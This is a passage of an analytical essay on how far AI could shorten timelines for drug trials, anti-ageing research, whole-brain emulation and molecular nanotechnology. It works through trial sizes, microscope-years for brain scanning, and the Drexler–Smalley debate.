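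The next trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 ml more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 ml. This result is promising, but only 18 patients took that dose. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, the plan is to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks.

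That forecast closely matches the typical delays of 16 months to enrol patients, 12 months of treatment and 1.3 years of review, which total 3.6 years. Only the treatment period is needed for patients' bodies to respond, so faster enrolment and review could save up to 2.6 years without any improvement in the drug. But rentosertib could still fail, as 45% of drugs do in Phase III.

The other prominent result of 2026 concerns the kind of basic discovery that Amodei thinks drives progress. About 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the work as a way to speed up such discoveries and links to Amodei's essay. Weeks later, nobody knew what the system did. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

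*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the enzymes in Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished research his team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

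Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The agents' 21 hours covered only the search, so comparing the two times doesn't measure a speed-up. Finding out what the system does, and whether anyone can use it, will take experiments. If the system resembles CRISPR in its history as well as its structure, that work will take longer than noticing the repeats did.

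### Slowing ageing

Treatments for ageing are the hardest to test quickly, because the most important result is how long people live. Amodei suggests that a compressed century could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He points out that existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. A 50-year-old who started such a treatment today would not turn 150 until 2126.

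Researchers wouldn't have to wait that long to see whether people were dying at a lower rate. At 70, a person's chance of dying within a year is about 2%, and it doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing from then on, so the risk doubles every 16 years. By the same statistical standards as before, a ten-year trial would need about 2,200 people aged 70 to detect the difference in deaths. A five-year trial would need about 22,000, and a two-year trial about 380,000.

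If AI made very large trials cheap to run, they could shorten the wait for results. But they work best in old people. A ten-year trial that started with 40-year-olds would need about 26,000 participants, because so few people die in their forties. A short trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts, or whether decades of treatment cause harm.

The alternative is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Ageing clocks, for example, use signs such as chemical marks on DNA to estimate how far a body has aged. Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing researchers lack. With a marker that responded within six months, they could run about 20 rounds of testing in a decade instead of one. They could drop failures early, compare doses and improve a drug several times before starting a long trial.

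A drug can change a marker of ageing without slowing ageing. Hair dye, for example, hides grey hair without making anyone younger. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack had seemed a good sign of danger, but a trial in the late 1980s found that drugs which suppressed them also increased deaths. Stored blood samples from old studies could quickly show which markers predict survival, but not whether changing a marker with a new drug makes people live longer. Testing that would take at least one trial long enough to count deaths, and possibly more, because a marker that works for one type of drug may fail for another.

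Regulation adds further delay. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as a surrogate endpoint in osteoporosis trials. It took that long because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and unclear, not because of the science. AI could combine and analyze the data much faster if the companies agreed to share it.

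Rentosertib is an early example of the problem. It has shifted ageing clocks in patients, but Griffin (2026), writing in the doctor's newsletter *The Arising*, still treats breathing and safety as the decisive tests. If a drug targets ageing itself, regulators could approve it based on a marker and require a long trial afterwards. People might then be able to take it within a few years of its discovery, but it would take perhaps another ten years to learn whether it helped them live longer.

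## Whole-brain emulation

Even if AI did all the thinking, copying a brain into a computer would still involve waiting for neurons to grow in dishes and chemicals to soak through tissue, though it wouldn't require years of trials in patients. Forecasts differ on how long this would take. In one detailed schedule, the first human emulation comes about a year after superintelligence, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus give mind uploading only a 1% chance of happening within five years of AGI.

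### Wiring and rules

Emulating a particular person's brain requires scanning its wiring and, separately, learning the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The scan has to record which neurons connect and how strongly. It captures what is specific to that person, but simulating the brain's activity from it also requires the rules.

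*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, proposed that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, using only a database of its parts and the "local update rules" that change its state from moment to moment. If this is right, AI could copy a mind without first explaining how it works, but it would have to make an enormous number of measurements, which are harder to speed up than thinking.

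The roadmap also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

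The rules governing neurons and synapses operate over very different timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biologists have known the basic equations for decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over fractions of a second and more lastingly over minutes or hours. New synapses form and old ones disappear over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry, and biologists understand them less well. Most current models leave them out, so the modelled brain can't learn. A human emulation without the slower changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory.

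Nobody knows how much chemical detail an emulation needs. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to model individual molecules, which would make emulation infeasible. Most researchers in the field hope that a coarser description of neurons and synapses will be enough.

### From worm to human

Max Schons led the work on the 2025 report and then wrote a more personal assessment, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The account below draws on both.

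| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete since 1986 | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% imaged and traced, with proofreading unfinished | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% imaged, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Simplified neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

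The worm is the hardest case for optimists to explain, because its wiring diagram is forty years old and nobody has produced a faithful emulation of its 300 neurons. One reason is that its signals don't always follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the diagram, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses.

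Another reason is a lack of recordings. The best ones cover about half of the worm's neurons while it is held still, and less than a third while it moves freely. Schons explains that a crawling worm twists so much that software loses track of its cells. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that emulation is impossible, since researchers have never had the data to do it properly. But it is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, draws the same conclusion in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

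The fly model is more impressive but still far from a complete fly, since it did not fly, learn or court a mate. Researchers at Berkeley used the full wiring diagram, sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and found activity that matched real flies reasonably well. They had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation showed that computers can handle that many neurons, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can copy a brain.

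No experiment has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each electrical spike. The 2025 preprint set that threshold, and the final version of January 2026, summarized in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, raised it to 95%.

Mapping is advancing faster than recording. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse wiring diagram would take up to 17 years. The most expensive part would be checking the computer's tracing by hand, which is the kind of work that AI does well. This would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for taking the images. Google has since released software that reduces the human checking about 80-fold. Schons now sees a path to a mouse diagram in about five years for $100 million, though the McGovern Institute's article, also from 2026, still estimates 10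 to 15 years.

### Forecasts that leave out AGI

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clearer path than AI. Its goal seemed well defined and perhaps reachable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far away AI was. They called their roadmap a first draft and stressed how speculative it was.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) used the roadmap's requirements to model when emulation might arrive. Each of its 100,000 simulations randomly selected the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices. The model assumed that serious scanning research would begin at some point in the following 30 years and take about a decade to succeed. The time neuroscience would take was much less certain. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience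 were all ready.

The median date was 2064. A quarter of the successful futures came before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040. Sandberg warned that the results largely combined his own guesses and that readers should take them "with a great deal of salt".

An earlier version gave a median of 2059. Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that it assumed computing costs would soon reach a floor and never fall further. Sandberg's revised version, which used different data, moved the median by only five years but cut the share of futures in which computers never became good enough for emulation from 51% to 20%.

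In the futures where Sandberg's emulations succeeded, computing was the last requirement to arrive 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%. That order looks out of date, because Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, and AI companies already run far larger clusters. Neuroscience is now the more likely bottleneck, unless an emulation needs much more chemical detail. Sandberg noted that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period without apparent progress. There might then already be enough computers to run many copies at once.

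Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The cost could easily be ten times higher, and the human date 20 to 50 years later, which extends the range to the late 2090s. Metaculus users are a little more pessimistic about the central date. Their median forecast for the first full human emulation is November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207 (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016).

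### A schedule that starts with superintelligence

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the memo and wrote most of its appendices. The schedule assumes around $10 billion for equipment and a superintelligent AI that designs experiments very well and makes tracing neurons nearly free. The remaining work is physical and has three stages.

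| Stage | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules | 3 months | 12 months |
| Validate on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

The memo gives "roughly 6 months" as the very optimistic case and more than a year as more realistic. The shortest times for its stages add up to a month more than the optimistic figure, but a little overlap would explain the difference. For example, researchers could prepare a mouse brain while the last test of the rules was still running. The memo's summary refers to "several years after AGI", which is longer than the slowest times for all the stages combined. Emulation would take that long only if some stages failed and had to start again, or if superintelligence came well after AGI.

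### Why the scan takes 16,000 microscope-years

Synapses are so small that a scan has to distinguish details about 15 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes can't do this. Electron microscopes can, but 20 of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

The memo's schedule relies on expansion microscopy instead. Technicians soak a piece of preserved brain in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue 16 to 24 times in each direction so that a light microscope can resolve the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins to help identify each synapse's type, whereas electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses but little of their chemistry.

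The most advanced version of this method imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. A microscope that ran all year would cover

8,760 / 6.5 × 0.001 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the scan would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes already collect images 56 times as fast, but without enough detail to trace the wiring. If someone could combine their speed with the newer way of preparing tissue, the total would fall to

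890,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years.

The whole estimate depends on that combination, which nobody has demonstrated. Without it, even a four-month scan would take about 2.7 million microscopes.

With it, a scan lasting two to four months would still need 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo estimates that the parts for each one would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which puts the total for parts between $2.4 billion and $9.6 billion. Without robots, preparing the tissue would take roughly 3,000 to 4,500 people four months.

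Money can shorten the imaging, because different microscopes can work on different pieces of brain at the same time. It shortens the chemistry much less, because each piece has to sit in a series of solutions for several days. The memo gives a minimum of several weeks for preparing a whole brain.

In the schedule, manufacturers also build the microscopes while other work goes on, so they would have to start before anyone knew exactly what the scan had to record. If the mouse tests then showed that the emulation needed three rounds of staining and imaging instead of one, the scan would need three times as many microscopes or take three times as long. Waiting for the mouse results before ordering would avoid this risk but add months of manufacturing time to the schedule.

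The appendices contain two errors. The first is a time of 6.5 hours for imaging a cubic millimetre, which was the time for a thousandth of one. At the faster speed, a cubic millimetre would take almost five days. The second is a width of 16 centimetres for the enlarged pieces. A one-millimetre cube that expands 16 times is 1.6 centimetres wide, so the laboratory would need about a thousandth of the gel the memo allows for. Neither error changes the figure of 16,000 microscope-years, but they are a reason to check the memo's other figures before relying on them.

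### Learning the rules and testing them

To learn how synapses change, researchers would ideally watch the same ones for days inside a working brain. Current methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only one moment. The memo's alternative is to grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and preserve them at different times. AI would then infer the rules of synaptic change from the differences between the samples.

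A million measurements at $30 to $100 each would cost around $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the task requires. The main delay is growing the neurons, which take one to three months to mature. The quickest case in the memo uses one batch to derive the rules and another to check them. If AI can't replace most experiments with simulation, the memo allows for three or four batches, which would take 6 to 12 months.

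Part of this delay looks avoidable. A laboratory that started a new batch every week would always have mature neurons ready, so researchers would have to wait only for new kinds of cells, such as ones with an altered gene. But slow changes would still take time to observe. If synapses appear and disappear over several weeks, observing this would take several weeks.

Simulation could save more time, but it is currently very expensive. In one study the memo cites, simulating ten seconds of activity among about a thousand molecules in one synapse's worth of tissue took 2,400 hours on a processor core. The memo estimates that a useful simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one, although it also yields more information because researchers can see every step. A superintelligence could probably find much cheaper ways to run such simulations, but it could not make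 a neuron in a dish mature in an afternoon, at least with present tools.

The mouse stage is small by comparison. According to the memo, imaging a mouse brain takes less than seven microscope-years, so 80 microscopes could do it in a month. Researchers could scan dozens of mice at once, but they would have to find a mistake, correct it and test the correction in sequence. The memo allows for one or two rounds of this. Five rounds would take ten months, even at an optimistic two months per round.

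The tests also have a limit that more equipment doesn't remove. Scanning kills the mouse, so nobody can compare the emulation's later behaviour with what the same mouse would have done. Researchers can record its brain beforehand and check whether the emulation reproduces the recording. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has recorded and scanned the brain of one young zebrafish, with 70,000 neurons. But a short recording can't be used to test whether an emulation learns and ages as the original would have.

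Small errors in an emulation's rules matter more for people than for mice. Antidepressants and sleeping pills make small chemical changes that can noticeably affect mood and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first and then drift from the person it was meant to copy. Friends could notice a large change within days, but a subtle one might take years to show.

### A few slow steps or dozens

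Schons doubts that AI would shorten his forecast much. He expects it to speed up some parts enormously, but thinks the gains won't multiply across a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go. He wasn't assuming superintelligence, and the memo's author agrees with him about that case. His argument still applies to the memo's schedule, because that schedule has so few steps.

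The formula (T − W) / S + W shows how much depends on this. Take 2048 as Schons's central date, so that T is 22 years, and suppose a constant speed-up of 40. If one of those years is waiting time, the emulation arrives after about a year and a half. If Schons's central date is 50 years too early, T rises to 72 and the delay to 2.8 years. But if T stays at 22 and the waiting time is five years instead of one, the delay is 5.4 years. Four extra years of waiting therefore matter far more than fifty extra years of other difficulties. (Schons's forecast already includes some help from AI, so these delays are slightly too short.)

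The quickest version of the memo's schedule has about four physical steps in a row: two batches of neurons, one mouse and one human. Thirty steps of two months each would take five years, however fast the AI could think between them. So the disagreement is mostly about how many rounds of trial and error researchers would need.

Past experience suggests that more than four rounds would be needed. The zebrafish project took five years and hundreds of attempts to record and scan one fish, and its tracing was still unfinished when Schons wrote. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes and could run many attempts in parallel, but the first complete attempt at something as complicated as a mouse brain still seems unlikely to work. Twenty rounds of two months would take a little over three years, which seems a more reasonable guess than six months.

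### The 1% forecast

In 2024 the Metaculus user will_aldred posted a question that asks for a much shorter prediction, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In November 2025, the 76 people who had answered put the chance at 1%. This appears to contradict a schedule of 7 to 20 months.

Some of the gap arises because the memo's schedule has AGI in its title, but the calculation assumes superintelligence. One of Metaculus's definitions of a weak form of AGI relies on tests such as conversation and common-sense reasoning. A system could pass those long before it could run a neuroscience programme better than any human team. On the memo's schedule, uploading would happen within five years of AGI only if superintelligence followed AGI within 40 to 53 months.

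The forecasts also have different endpoints. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that produces a mind from a *person emulation*, which reproduces a particular mind. Schons expects the first human models to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains, so his late-2040s date is for something less than most people mean by uploading. The memo's schedule includes scanning a particular person, but to get a working upload, someone would still have to run the result and show that it was the same mind in more than a superficial sense.

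It is also unclear whether anyone would choose to emulate a brain. The scan destroys the brain, so it needs a volunteer who is dying or willing to die, and probably a change in the law. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, while ordinary AI could do the same intellectual work for far less. A government or company with a superintelligence would have many other uses for $10 billion of equipment.

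Several moderate doubts can combine to make an outcome very unlikely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives early enough, a 25% chance that someone then pays for an emulation project and gets permission, a 30% chance that it works in time and a 25% chance that the result counts as uploading a person. The chance of all four is about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and only one of them concerns the speed of the science. If the last three were all 50%, the total would be 7.5%.

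Different definitions can therefore explain most of the gap, but only if we also make fairly pessimistic guesses about everything else. A forecast of 1% still seems too low. The same page lists a 65% chance of widely available treatments for radical life extension within five years of AGI, so Metaculus users don't generally expect biology to hold AI back that much. They may regard uploading as science fiction. The forecast is also a poor guide to what would be technically possible, because it would be just as low if emulation were easy but nobody wanted it.

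### Could a superintelligence find a better scanner?

Even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, according to the memo. The information is spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in details about 15 nanometres across. MRI is thousands of times too coarse, and light scatters before it gets far into a living brain. X-rays can now resolve details of less than 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue, but only in tiny samples, and scanning a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years. The memo acknowledges that its search for alternatives was not very thorough.

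These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will scan a living brain from outside the skull, but they don't rule out a better method in general. The memo also suggests that it may be impossible to get so much data out of a living brain quickly enough. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the difficult part is reaching every synapse rather than transmitting the data. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring amounts to roughly two petabytes, which one optical fibre carrying 100 gigabits a second could transmit in two days. Raw images of the brain would take up about 500,000 times as much space, but a device that identified each synapse on the spot wouldn't need to send them.

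Tiny machines inside the brain might be able to do that. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063, and named minuscule probes that gather data in a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors. The probes' ability to track the same synapses from day to day would be a larger advantage than their speed, because researchers could then learn the slow rules directly instead of piecing them together from dead neurons. But if emulation depends on such probes, researchers would first have to develop them, show that billions of them didn't disturb the brain, and wait while the brain learned something.

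Less exotic improvements could also help. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour and makes the neuron easier to follow. If this allowed a scan to use points twice as wide in each direction, the scan would have an eighth as many points to image and would take 2,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000. It would still have to show the synapses clearly, and neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, which is easier to arrange in a mouse than in a person.

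A better scanner might not bring emulation much closer, though. The human scan accounts for only 2 to 4 months of the memo's schedule. Even if the scan were instant, the other stages would take 5 to 16 months. The schedule would shorten most if there were a way to learn the slow rules without growing neurons and waiting for them to change.

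## Molecular nanotechnology

Reading every synapse in a living brain would probably require probes so small that only molecular nanotechnology, which builds things by placing molecules in chosen positions, could make them. Living cells are full of molecular machines, so physics allows some version of this. K. Eric Drexler has calculated that artificial versions could be much faster and stronger, but nobody has built one. People who have worked on the problem disagree about whether a superintelligence could develop the technology after a few tests or would need years in the laboratory.

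### What the term covers

Most of what people call nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that the US government's broad definition of nanotechnology includes carbon nanotubes, shapes folded from DNA, and scanning tunnelling microscopes. None of these lets anyone program the production of large objects, as atomically precise manufacturing would. A nanotube factory, for example, makes nanotubes in bulk by ordinary chemistry, without controlling where individual atoms go.

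Protein engineering comes closer. The designer picks a sequence of amino acids, and a ribosome, one of the cell's molecular machines, links them in that order. The ribosome follows a program but can only make chains, which then fold by themselves in water. Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so its position determines where a bond forms. Chemists call this *mechanosynthesis*. In principle it could produce diamond-like materials far stiffer than any protein.

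### Why smaller machines work faster

Drexler made the detailed case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Much of it rests on a simple scaling argument. Take an arm of length L. The force that its material can stand grows with its cross-section, L², but its mass grows with L³, so its greatest acceleration is proportional to 1/L. If it accelerates over a distance L, it reaches the same speed whatever its size. A short arm has less far to go at that speed, so

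operations per second ∝ speed / L ∝ 1 / L.

An arm one metre long that moves at one metre per second makes about one movement a second, while an arm a millionth as long moving at the same speed makes about a million. Each movement handles a part sized in proportion to the arm, so the smaller machine also processes its own weight in parts a million times as fast. Drexler's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* gives the same factor of a million for nanoscale machinery over conventional machinery.

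According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), the arm designed in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and takes nearly twenty minutes to assemble its own weight in protein.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) points out that devices this small would be hard to use directly for many purposes. A single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of carbon. Making a kilogram of carbon parts in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms working at once, which together would weigh only about a gram.

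*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's design for a desktop factory that would join the pieces in ten stages, with successive stages using larger machines to assemble larger parts at lower frequencies. It would take in small organic molecules and make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in about an hour. The last stages would handle large parts at familiar speeds, so the whole factory would not be a million times as productive as an ordinary one.

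Heat is the obvious threat to such precision, since every part shakes at room temperature. If a support of stiffness k holds a part in place, the part's typical displacement is

√(k_B × T / k),

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. Drexler assumes a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, which gives 0.014 nanometres. A part would have to move about 0.15 nanometres, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, to end up in the wrong place. He estimates that errors could be as rare as one in 10^15 operations. At that rate, a kilogram of carbon placed atom by atom would still contain about 50 billion errors, so his designs include spare components and tolerate faults.

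By the same formula, an arm a hundredth as stiff, as one made of protein might be, would shake by 0.14 nanometres, almost a bond length. It could still do precise chemistry, as enzymes do, but only by relying on molecules that fit together and react in just one way.

### Calculated rather than demonstrated

All these speeds and error rates come from calculations. Drexler chose stiff, diamond-like parts because small errors in simulating them hardly affect the result. He acknowledges that these parts will be among the hardest to make, and that researchers currently have to choose between designs they can build and designs they can model reliably. His calculations are therefore most reliable for the machines that laboratories are furthest from building.

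Rintamaki, who has worked through the early chapters of Drexler's book in detail, finds the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, though the machines might be slower or weaker than the book suggests. Later studies found more sources of friction in Drexler's mechanical computers than he had allowed for. Rintamaki also distrusts Drexler's treatment of nanoscale parts as smooth, continuous material. Drexler assumes that a single fault quickly and obviously stops a component, but some faults could be slow and hard to notice.

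In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the book's analysis. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments to find out. Drexler describes its recommendations as favourable, which is accurate in the sense that the committee found no law of physics that ruled out such systems.

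### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's nanoscale robots would never arrive.

Smalley argued that a bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot that adds one atom also has to control its neighbours. It would need an extra finger for each neighbour, and the fingers, being made of atoms, would not fit into a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would stick to the finger holding it and could not be released in the right spot.

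Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains this reply and three other letters.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, then used it to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and so can't make anything that water would spoil. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If the machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

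Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed nearby could do the job water does for an enzyme. Holding the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the angle or the ingredients, or make something else.

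In the letter that ended the exchange, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it usually won't be the one you want. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

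Drexler had the better of the argument about whether such machines are possible. Ribosomes are a counterexample to the fat fingers objection, and chemists already made diamond and semiconductors without water. But Smalley's last point was a good one, and Drexler could not have settled it in a letter, because chemists have to find out how long the list of reliable reactions is reaction by reaction.

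### Moving atoms, 1990 to 2026

In 1990, Don Eigler's team at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. This kind of microscope brings a sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the current between them. Xenon atoms hardly stick to the metal, so the tip could drag them around without breaking or making a chemical bond. In 2003 a Japanese group did something closer to Drexler's proposal, using only mechanical force to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back. Rintamaki calls this one of the most important results in the field, but says an experimental "dark age" followed.

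*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the most ambitious attempt to go further, the Nanofactory Collaboration. This group, led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to build diamond by mechanosynthesis and hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. One of its designs was a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms and leaves the pair on a diamond surface.

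In simulations, the tool had trouble releasing the carbon pair. The pair bonded to the diamond easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts, but pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind took about 5 electronvolts, more than it took to rip the pair back off the surface. The germanium tool failed in four of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools that touched would also fuse. This is a milder form of Smalley's sticky finger problem, an engineering problem rather than a law of nature. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, but Titotal found that hard to believe.

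The experiments never got far enough to check this. Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham, the only experimental team in the collaboration, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group anywhere had clearly imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, so the team could not have told whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Titotal concluded that depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and that research in the area had largely stopped.

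That verdict is now out of date. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon. The method inverts the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope by standing tall molecules on a flat surface and moving a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule first acts as a probe to image the chip, then delivers its two carbon atoms to the chip.

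Each tool carries the carbon pair on a germanium atom, with an iodine atom as a cap. Removing the iodine makes the tool reactive and changes the image it produces, so the researchers can see whether it is ready. This deals with the problem that stopped the Nottingham group, though on an easier material. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that a related tool can remove silicon as well. So far, the researchers have used only the simplest movements, lining the chip up sideways and then moving it straight up and down. More intricate movements and building blocks other than carbon pairs remain future work.

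AI has begun to operate the microscope. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), software found carbon monoxide molecules on copper, assigned each one to a target position and planned its path. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusted the voltage, current and speed during the moves. The molecules slide across the copper, so this is closer to Eigler's moving of xenon atoms than to mechanosynthesis. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a harder case from the same year, in which a deep-learning system ran reactions by itself at single chosen bonds in molecules on gold.

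Rintamaki divides the path to Drexler's factory into five milestones.

| Milestone | State of the art in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make or break chosen bonds mechanically | Done, on very cold surfaces in a vacuum |
| Build a three-dimensional structure this way | Small arrangements of carbon on silicon |
| Build a motor this way | Not done |
| Build an assembler, a machine that can build others | Not done |
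| Make an object large enough to see and hold | Not done |

Reaching the fourth milestone with microscopes alone would be very slow. A microscope that placed one atom a minute without mistakes would need more than seven years to place the 4 million atoms in Drexler's arm. A thousand microscopes could make the pieces in a few days, but nobody has shown how to join them.

### The argument for a short delay

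Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could get through all this quickly. Evolution produced working molecular machines through blind variation. An engineer who understands chemistry should be able to do better, and Yudkowsky points out that nothing in physics limits molecular machines to materials as weak as protein. The machines found in biology are therefore a lower limit on what intelligence could design.

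Nanoscale experiments can also be quick. A chemical reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a single drop of liquid holds trillions of molecules to try it on. Researchers today spend most of their laboratory time deciding what to try, ordering materials, preparing samples and working out what went wrong. A superintelligence would do the thinking almost instantly and could have robots handle much of the rest.

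It might also need very few tests. Many scientists once thought predicting how proteins fold was hopeless, but AlphaFold has largely solved the problem. Rintamaki recalls Yudkowsky saying in a debate that designing the first molecular machines might be something like a special case of protein folding, and that past experiments might already contain enough information.

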